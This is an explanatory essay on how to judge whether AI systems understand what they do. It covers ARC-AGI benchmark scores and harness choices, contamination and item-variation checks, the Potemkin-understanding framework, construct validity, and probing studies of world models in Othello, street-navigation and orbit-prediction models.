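In the first example, the blue shape stays and the red one disappears. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the shape on the left, or the largest shape. In the second example, the blue cell on the left disappears and the red square stays, so only the rule about size fits both examples. The yellow shape in the test grid has four cells and the green one has two, so the answer is the same grid without the green cells. Yellow and green don't appear in the examples, so remembering what happened to blue or red doesn't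 help.

Random guessing has almost no chance of success here, because ARC grids use ten colours and there are 10^12 ways to fill even these 12 cells. But a correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. "Keep the widest shape" also fits both examples and gives the same answer, and the score depends only on the grid. Researchers have used a related set of puzzles, ConceptARC, to check which rules systems rely on.

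### Harder grids, then games without instructions

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts that faster progress during the 2024 contest showed the organisers they needed a harder test. Shortly after the contest ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, also did very well on the first version. The second version still uses grids, but solvers have to apply several rules together or in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 in the first version.

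The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Commercial systems did better. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. In the contest, where entries run without internet access, the December 2026 winner reached 91.25% with open-source AI, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

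These scores are hard to interpret as efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the systems may have had a lot of practice. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes, millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports good evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think was trained on ARC material. Testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colour code, and in its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

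ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they accepted some lucky wins on the easy opening levels. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

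The scoring rewards players who need few actions. For each level, the scorers divide the median number of actions taken by people who completed it by the number the AI took, and square the result. If the human median is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the scorers limit the credit for beating the human median.

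The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. At launch, the best AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on private games.

### What the harness changes

At first the foundation put as little software as possible around the models it tested, because early trials had made it wary of anything more elaborate. Each model received the same short prompt and no tools, and its visible replies were kept from one turn to the next. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, as such software is called, while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that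 scores from specially built harnesses did not carry over to unfamiliar games and partly measured the ingenuity of the people who built them.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI criticised how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its remaining moves and brief notes. OpenAI's researchers switched on two settings the company already used in its products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

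The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted settings like these provided that nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3, all customers could use them, and testers disclosed the settings and the cost. The Decoder also compared OpenAI's 38.3% with a 30.2% score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but that comparison is unreliable because OpenAI's figure came from the easier public games.

When OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September 2026, the foundation tested it on private games in two ways. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the visible notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different settings of how much the model reasons:

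| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Many news stories, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The 0.50% from the March launch is also best compared with 62.7%.

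The two harnesses turn the same trained model into two different embedded systems. If a person forgot every thought after each move and had only a notepad, their score would depend on how well they took notes as well as on how well they learned games. The human testers had no such handicap, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize gives this reason for keeping it, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. It now publishes both scores.

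OpenAI says that Astra has reached the test's ceiling. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much more open-ended. Live Science also reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't seem to apply to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize says the adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work and doesn't supply hints about the games. A better criticism is that outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

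With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games quickly once it starts playing. But the action count excludes computation and any practice on similar games during training. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. So whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on which resources the comparison includes.

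Astra's notes also contain clues about how it plays. It invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. On an ability-based account, the notes are helpful but unnecessary, since the scores already show what the system can do. Someone with a model-based account would want to know whether Astra uses the notes to choose its moves. A tester could check this by changing the recorded position and seeing whether Astra's next move changes to match.

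## Ruling out right answers reached the wrong way

A system can get a test item right without having the capacity that the test is for. It may use a shortcut, like the word association in the racecar sentence. There may also be contamination, meaning that the training data contained the item or a close copy of it, so that the system can return a stored answer as LOOK-UP does. Anyone who wants to treat a score as evidence of understanding can run some checks first:

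- Look for contamination.
- Reword or alter the items.
- Ask the system to use a concept as well as define it.
- Ask for the rule behind an answer as well as the answer.
- Compare the system's mistakes with people's.

### Writing new items

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test items. But companies rarely publish that data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. Outsiders therefore depend on indirect signs, like the ARC colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. They can also write new items and see whether models score as well on them.

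ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". It has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. Anyone who has found a puzzle's rule should get all ten right, apart from slips. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The low share of fully solved puzzles is therefore compatible with a model that has the rule for some puzzles and not for others.

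*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compared scores on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with scores on 50 new ones written by hand. GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 31%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 89% to 45% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 88% to 64%. Contamination probably explains part of this, since Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public puzzles. But the new puzzles also seem harder, and nobody has measured how much harder people find them. To separate the two explanations, testers would need new puzzles that people solve as often as the old ones.

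### Changing the items

In most tests with ARC puzzles, the model receives each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers call this experiment preliminary and suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits. Alternatively, rows of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read, because its software may split them into tokens less regularly. Either way, the score with digits overstates how well the model would do on the same puzzles in an unfamiliar notation.

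Swapping symbols should leave the answer unchanged. Testers can also alter a premise so that the right answer changes and a memorised one becomes wrong. In the letter puzzle "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?", the usual answer is *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A tester can then swap *k* and *l* in the alphabet and ask what *ijl* changes to. The right answer is *ijk*, because *k* now follows *l*, but someone who goes by the familiar alphabet would answer *ijm*.

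In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched people on ordinary letter puzzles. Hodel and West, and later Lewis and Mitchell, tested variations of these puzzles. According to Beger and colleagues' summary, the variations hurt the performance of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not of people. Matching people on the original puzzles was therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 solved them as people do. Both models are old, so current systems may perform differently.

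### Keystones and potemkins

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly can be fairly sure the student would recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this inference works for people and may fail for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, supposedly facades with nothing behind them.

Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns each string in *X* either 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is *f\**. The set *F*ₕ consists of *f\** and every misunderstanding that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on every string in *S* must equal *f\**. "Minimal" means that if any string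 were removed from *S*, some human misunderstanding would agree with *f\** on all the remaining strings.

For example, say a haiku is any three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. The last row of the table shows a misunderstanding that no person has.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 4-4-4 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about a fish |
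|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| Human error: 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Human error: any three lines | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Model error: 5-7-5, but never about fish | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

The two poems about rain are a keystone set. People who expect 5-8-5 misjudge the first, and people who accept any three lines misjudge the second. A person who judges both correctly must have the right interpretation, so there is no need to ask about the fish poem. The model also judges both correctly, but it gets the fish poem wrong.

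Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on a whole keystone set but not everywhere. They call each string it gets wrong a potemkin. If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that language models might have, keystone sets are valid tests for models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, though it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. Exams written for people aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, because they only had to catch human mistakes.

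### How often models failed to use what they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to classify examples, write examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, which reduced the risk that the models had already seen them. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly judged that its own line didn't rhyme.

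The second procedure needs no human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. In a separate query, the same model grades the answers. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the model rejects its own answer or accepts the version with the error. In a simpler variant, which they call a test of incoherence, the model writes an example or a non-example of a concept and later classifies it as one or the other. The researchers ran both tests on nine models.

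The published error rates are easy to misread because the researchers doubled them wherever guessing would be right half the time. A rate of 1 therefore means performance no better than chance.

| Task | Published rate | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Write examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
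| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The study's biggest weakness is that it didn't test people on the same tasks. Potemkins are supposed to be patterns of answers that no human would give, but the evidence for this is a selection of striking mistakes. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story about a relationship. The models had to spot biases like this in Reddit posts, where the right answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. In game theory, where some tasks required a payoff table that met exact numerical conditions, GPT-4o failed seven of the nine writing tasks. It failed only two of eleven when writing examples of psychological biases. Some of the game theory failures may have been arithmetic mistakes.

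Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that a definition is too easy a keystone. They simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. This answers the objection about definitions well, but it doesn't answer the one about slips. In the formal framework, a single wrong answer makes *f* different from *f\**, so a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a line would not count as understanding haikus.

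The claim that the automatic procedure gives a lower bound on potemkins has a similar problem. The argument is that whenever a model disagrees with its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. The procedure also misses some errors that the answer and the grade share. But a wrong grade can also come from carelessness, or from a "subtle error" that the model failed to insert. So the procedure gives a lower bound on mistakes, but not necessarily on misunderstandings.

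### The same method with newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues applied the method to newer models, using ARC puzzles instead of the original 32 concepts. For each puzzle, a model had to define the rule by writing a Python program. It also had to judge whether five new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair that did, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

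On the 400 public puzzles, the five models passed all five tasks between 21% and 58% of the time, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores for ordinary ARC answers. Much of this gap comes from requiring five passes, since someone with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five more often than they would have if their successes on the separate tasks were independent.

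The better comparison is how often a model went wrong after writing a correct program. The published counts imply that the five models together did so in about 7% of judgments about pairs of grids and 16% of attempts to invent a pair. GPT-5.4 misjudged only 90 of 3,185 pairs, or 3%. On the 50 new puzzles, the error rates rose to about 19% for judging pairs and 40% for inventing them, although the models wrote few correct programs for these puzzles. So current models still fail to use rules they can state, especially on new puzzles.

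Most of those errors contradicted the model's own correct program. Beger and colleagues consider this direct evidence of Potemkin-like failure. But each task began in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written. A person would normally remember the rule from one task to the next, but the model had to work it out again and may have found a different one. Even when the task was identical, GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

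The researchers partly controlled for this by asking five more questions about each of 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Asking about one use of the rule five times exposed a failure nearly as often (20.2% of the time) as asking about five different uses (25.5%). The programs that GPT-5.4 had written for these puzzles never failed, even on 10,000 additional examples. So the model had found the right rule for these puzzles and stated it in full at least once, and its later failures look more like unreliability than a hidden misunderstanding.

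### Right grids from unintended rules

Asking a model for the rule behind its answer can reveal a shortcut that the answer alone doesn't show. In the 2025 study, Beger and colleagues had OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had used. The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples but missed that idea, and those that didn't fit the examples.

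In one puzzle, the grid is a strip of colours, each represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours. In another puzzle, about shapes stacked on top of each other, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. That rule works for all of the puzzle's test grids, so adding more of the same kind would not have exposed it, and a tester would need a stack with a solid shape at the bottom.

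With text input, medium reasoning effort and Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, while people got 73% right on their first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people, so o3's score was a big advance on GPT-4's. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

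The comparison with people is only approximate. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and leaving these out raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used a shortcut based on digits. A model's stated rule may not be what produced its answer, although the rule and grid matched in more than 90% of cases. Even so, the gap between 9% and 27% is large, and the examples show that some right answers depended on features the designers thought were meaningless.

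### When a low score is misleading

Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone does on a test (performance) from the underlying ability (competence). A student who knows algebra may fail an exam because the photocopy is illegible. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines need this distinction. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a related argument in an article on anthropocentric bias, the tendency to treat the human way of doing something as the standard for machines.

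The ConceptARC study includes a clear example. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of digits, the scores collapsed, but the stated rules were often right:

| Model, with pictures and Python tools | Correct grids | Rules that captured the intended idea |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Gemini's score of 5.8% therefore understates how often it found the idea behind a puzzle, which was about four times that rate. But the models also stated far fewer intended rules with pictures than with text, so poor vision is only part of the explanation.

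The format of an answer can affect the score. With text input and no tools, Claude scored 60.2%, but its score rose to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids with formatting errors such as misplaced commas. The size of the grid may matter too. Tidying up a noisy picture requires copying out nearly the whole grid, and on those puzzles o3 scored 47% and people 89%. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Because the answers differ so much in size, these scores don't show that o3 understands counting but not tidying up.

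A tester can reduce these problems by removing demands unrelated to the capacity being tested. They might accept any readable format, or first check that the model can copy a grid accurately. But if they keep changing the prompt until the model succeeds, the prompt may be supplying part of the solution. And if they count every failure as a performance problem, no result could show that the model lacks the competence. A tester who explains a failure this way should therefore make a prediction, for instance that the model will succeed on smaller grids.

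Anthropocentric bias can also affect how people judge successes. An unintended rule can still be correct, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, and a system might understand something in a way that no person does. A rule should be judged by how widely it works. Claude's rule about the middle colour would fail if someone assigned the digits differently, whereas another strange rule might work on every puzzle that the human rule solves. On an ability-based account, that second rule would be as good as the human one, but someone with a model-based account might object that it leaves out the idea of a middle.

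### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because traits like extraversion can't be measured directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, sets out several parts of this question. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the capacity, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that capacity. The Winograd Schema Challenge had face validity as a test of common sense but lacked content validity.

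Two further kinds of validity depend on comparing scores from different tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same capacity agree with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less closely with tests of other capacities. If scores on picture puzzles tracked eyesight more closely than they tracked scores on other reasoning tests, "abstract reasoning" would be a poor name for what the puzzles measure.

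The Potemkin study's two automatic tests both check whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, but they rank the models differently. GPT-4o was the worst of the nine models at recognising its own examples, with a rate of 0.64, but the third best at grading its own answers, with 0.46. Gemini 2.0 had one of the lowest rates on the first test, 0.09, and the highest on the second, 0.86. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Nine models are too few to show that the tests tend to rank models in opposite orders, but there is no sign that they measure the same thing. A general claim that one model has more Potemkin understanding than another would therefore depend on which test was used.

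## Looking inside a model for a representation of the world

On a model-based account, a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding, so some researchers look inside AI systems for a world model. They usually study small models trained on one narrow kind of data, such as moves in a board game, because they then know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

### How a probe works

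When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher may want to know whether those numbers contain a certain fact, for example whether it is raining in a story that a language model is processing. To find out, the researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input and outputs a guess about the fact:

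1. Run many stories through the model and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each set of activations "raining" or "not raining".
3. Train the probe on most of the labelled sets, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the rest.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score *w* · *x* + *b*. A positive score means "raining". Suppose a layer has only two activations, the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −1. Activations of 3 and 1 then score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe's answer is "raining". Activations of 1 and 3 score 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the answer is "not raining". On a graph of the two activations, a straight line separates the two answers. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can use a curved boundary.

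A probe's training examples affect what it learns to detect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, imagine a probe trained to detect mentions of politicians. If none of the texts without politicians mention people or politics, the probe may learn to detect either of those instead.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, the moves of a board game determine where every piece is, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from activations that only record the moves. Researchers therefore also train probes on a network with random weights. If those probes do nearly as well, the model's training contributed little to the original probe's accuracy.

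To test whether the model uses the information, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes from "raining" to "not raining", then run the rest of the network. If the model uses this representation, its continuation of the story should mention umbrellas less often. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy that the edit missed.

### A model trained only on lists of moves

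In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a small language model trained on lists of moves from Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

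The model received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary token for each square. The input did not describe a board or identify which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers also trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

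The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. They also tested a model trained on expert games from a collection of about 140,000. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
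| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

For the intervention, Li and colleagues edited the model's activations in 1,000 positions as if one disc had changed colour. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared those with the model's eight most probable moves, and counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so a list with any errors has at least two, which means that after the edit the list was wrong in at most 6% of cases.

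The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have stored answers for these boards, so the result is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can recover the board if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white. The failure of earlier linear probes had suggested that the model stored the board in a more complicated form.

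The model represents a black disc as "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one turn later. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move, but its weights are fixed. The first team's linear probes failed because they were trained to detect each disc's color instead of whether it was "mine" or "yours". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing.

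The new description also made editing easier. Each square has one direction in the space of activations for "mine", another for "yours" and another for "empty". To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple α of the relevant direction *d* to the activations *x*, giving *x′* = *x* + α*d*. After they changed the colour of a disc, the model averaged 0.10 errors, about as few as with the first team's more complicated method. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

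In the second half of the game, however, the model often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board. It may use a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. It still uses the board, because edits to late positions changed its moves as the rules required, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small network.

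In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng finds the Othello work compelling evidence that language models build world models, and is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. The experiments refute the claim that predicting sequences can only teach a model surface statistics. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The board has only 64 squares, nothing is hidden, and the position determines exactly which tokens can come next. Ordinary text rarely restricts the next word so tightly, so a language model might predict it well with a much less complete picture of the world.

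### A city with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a larger world, the streets of Manhattan. They used taxi records and a map with 4,580 intersections to generate routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

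All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and linear probes could identify the current intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But a model can make legal moves without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

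Their own measures compare longer continuations. In the taxi data, the "state" is the current intersection and the destination. The possible routes from an intersection to a destination don't depend on how the taxi reached that intersection. The compression score is the share of cases in which the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. Allowing a continuation means giving every step in it a probability above 1%.

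The distinction scores compare routes that lead to different states, where some continuations are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the model produces that are real.

The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each step, they sometimes replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model then had to find its way from the new position. The last column of the table shows how often the models produced a valid route when the chance of a replacement at each step was 10%.

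| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variations | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that draws the city map implied by the models' routes. It uses real streets where it can and invents one only when a route can't be drawn without it. The map for the random-walk model had streets that were labelled "northwest" but ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

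The map shows what the model's routes would imply if they all described one city; the researchers did not find it inside the model. Despite the impossible streets on its map, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced about half of its turns. It had an advantage because the random walks it was trained on, like detours, include many turns that lead away from the destination.

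Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to the first team's two Othello models. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on expert games usually treated two sets of opening moves as different even when they led to the same board. Its games broke down as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves. Random games cover many positions that experts avoid, which may help a model learn the rules. But there were also far more random games than expert games, which could explain some of the difference.

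The researchers found similar inconsistency in general-purpose language models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about who sat in which of three seats when the clues allowed only one answer. But it scored only 21% on compression, which measures whether a model treats different sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements possible.

### Orbits without Newton's law

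Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could make predictions like Kepler's had also learned Newton's law. The researchers trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

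They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the model a small amount of training on a new task and looked at how it generalised, rather than reading its activations as an ordinary probe does. Many rules can fit a few examples, so the model's answers to new questions show which kinds of rules it tends to learn.

A simpler experiment from the same study shows how this works. A person walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, train the model on some labelled lists of moves, and ask it to label others. They repeat this with many different labellings. If the model has learned to keep track of the position, it should give the same label to lists that end in the same place and often give different labels to lists that end in different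 places.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks whose answers depended on this state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also tested directly whether the model could predict gravitational forces. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

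Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The software found a different formula in each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that received the true state directly.

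The five strange formulas may not be laws that the model follows, because a formula search always returns something, even if the predictions are close to noise. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the comparison system received the planets' masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the coordinates given to the model may have contained very little information about mass, which the force depends on. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the model had seen some of the true forces.

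The simulation also left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every orbit. This model learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning to generalise as Newton's law would, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a model could learn the law from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity.

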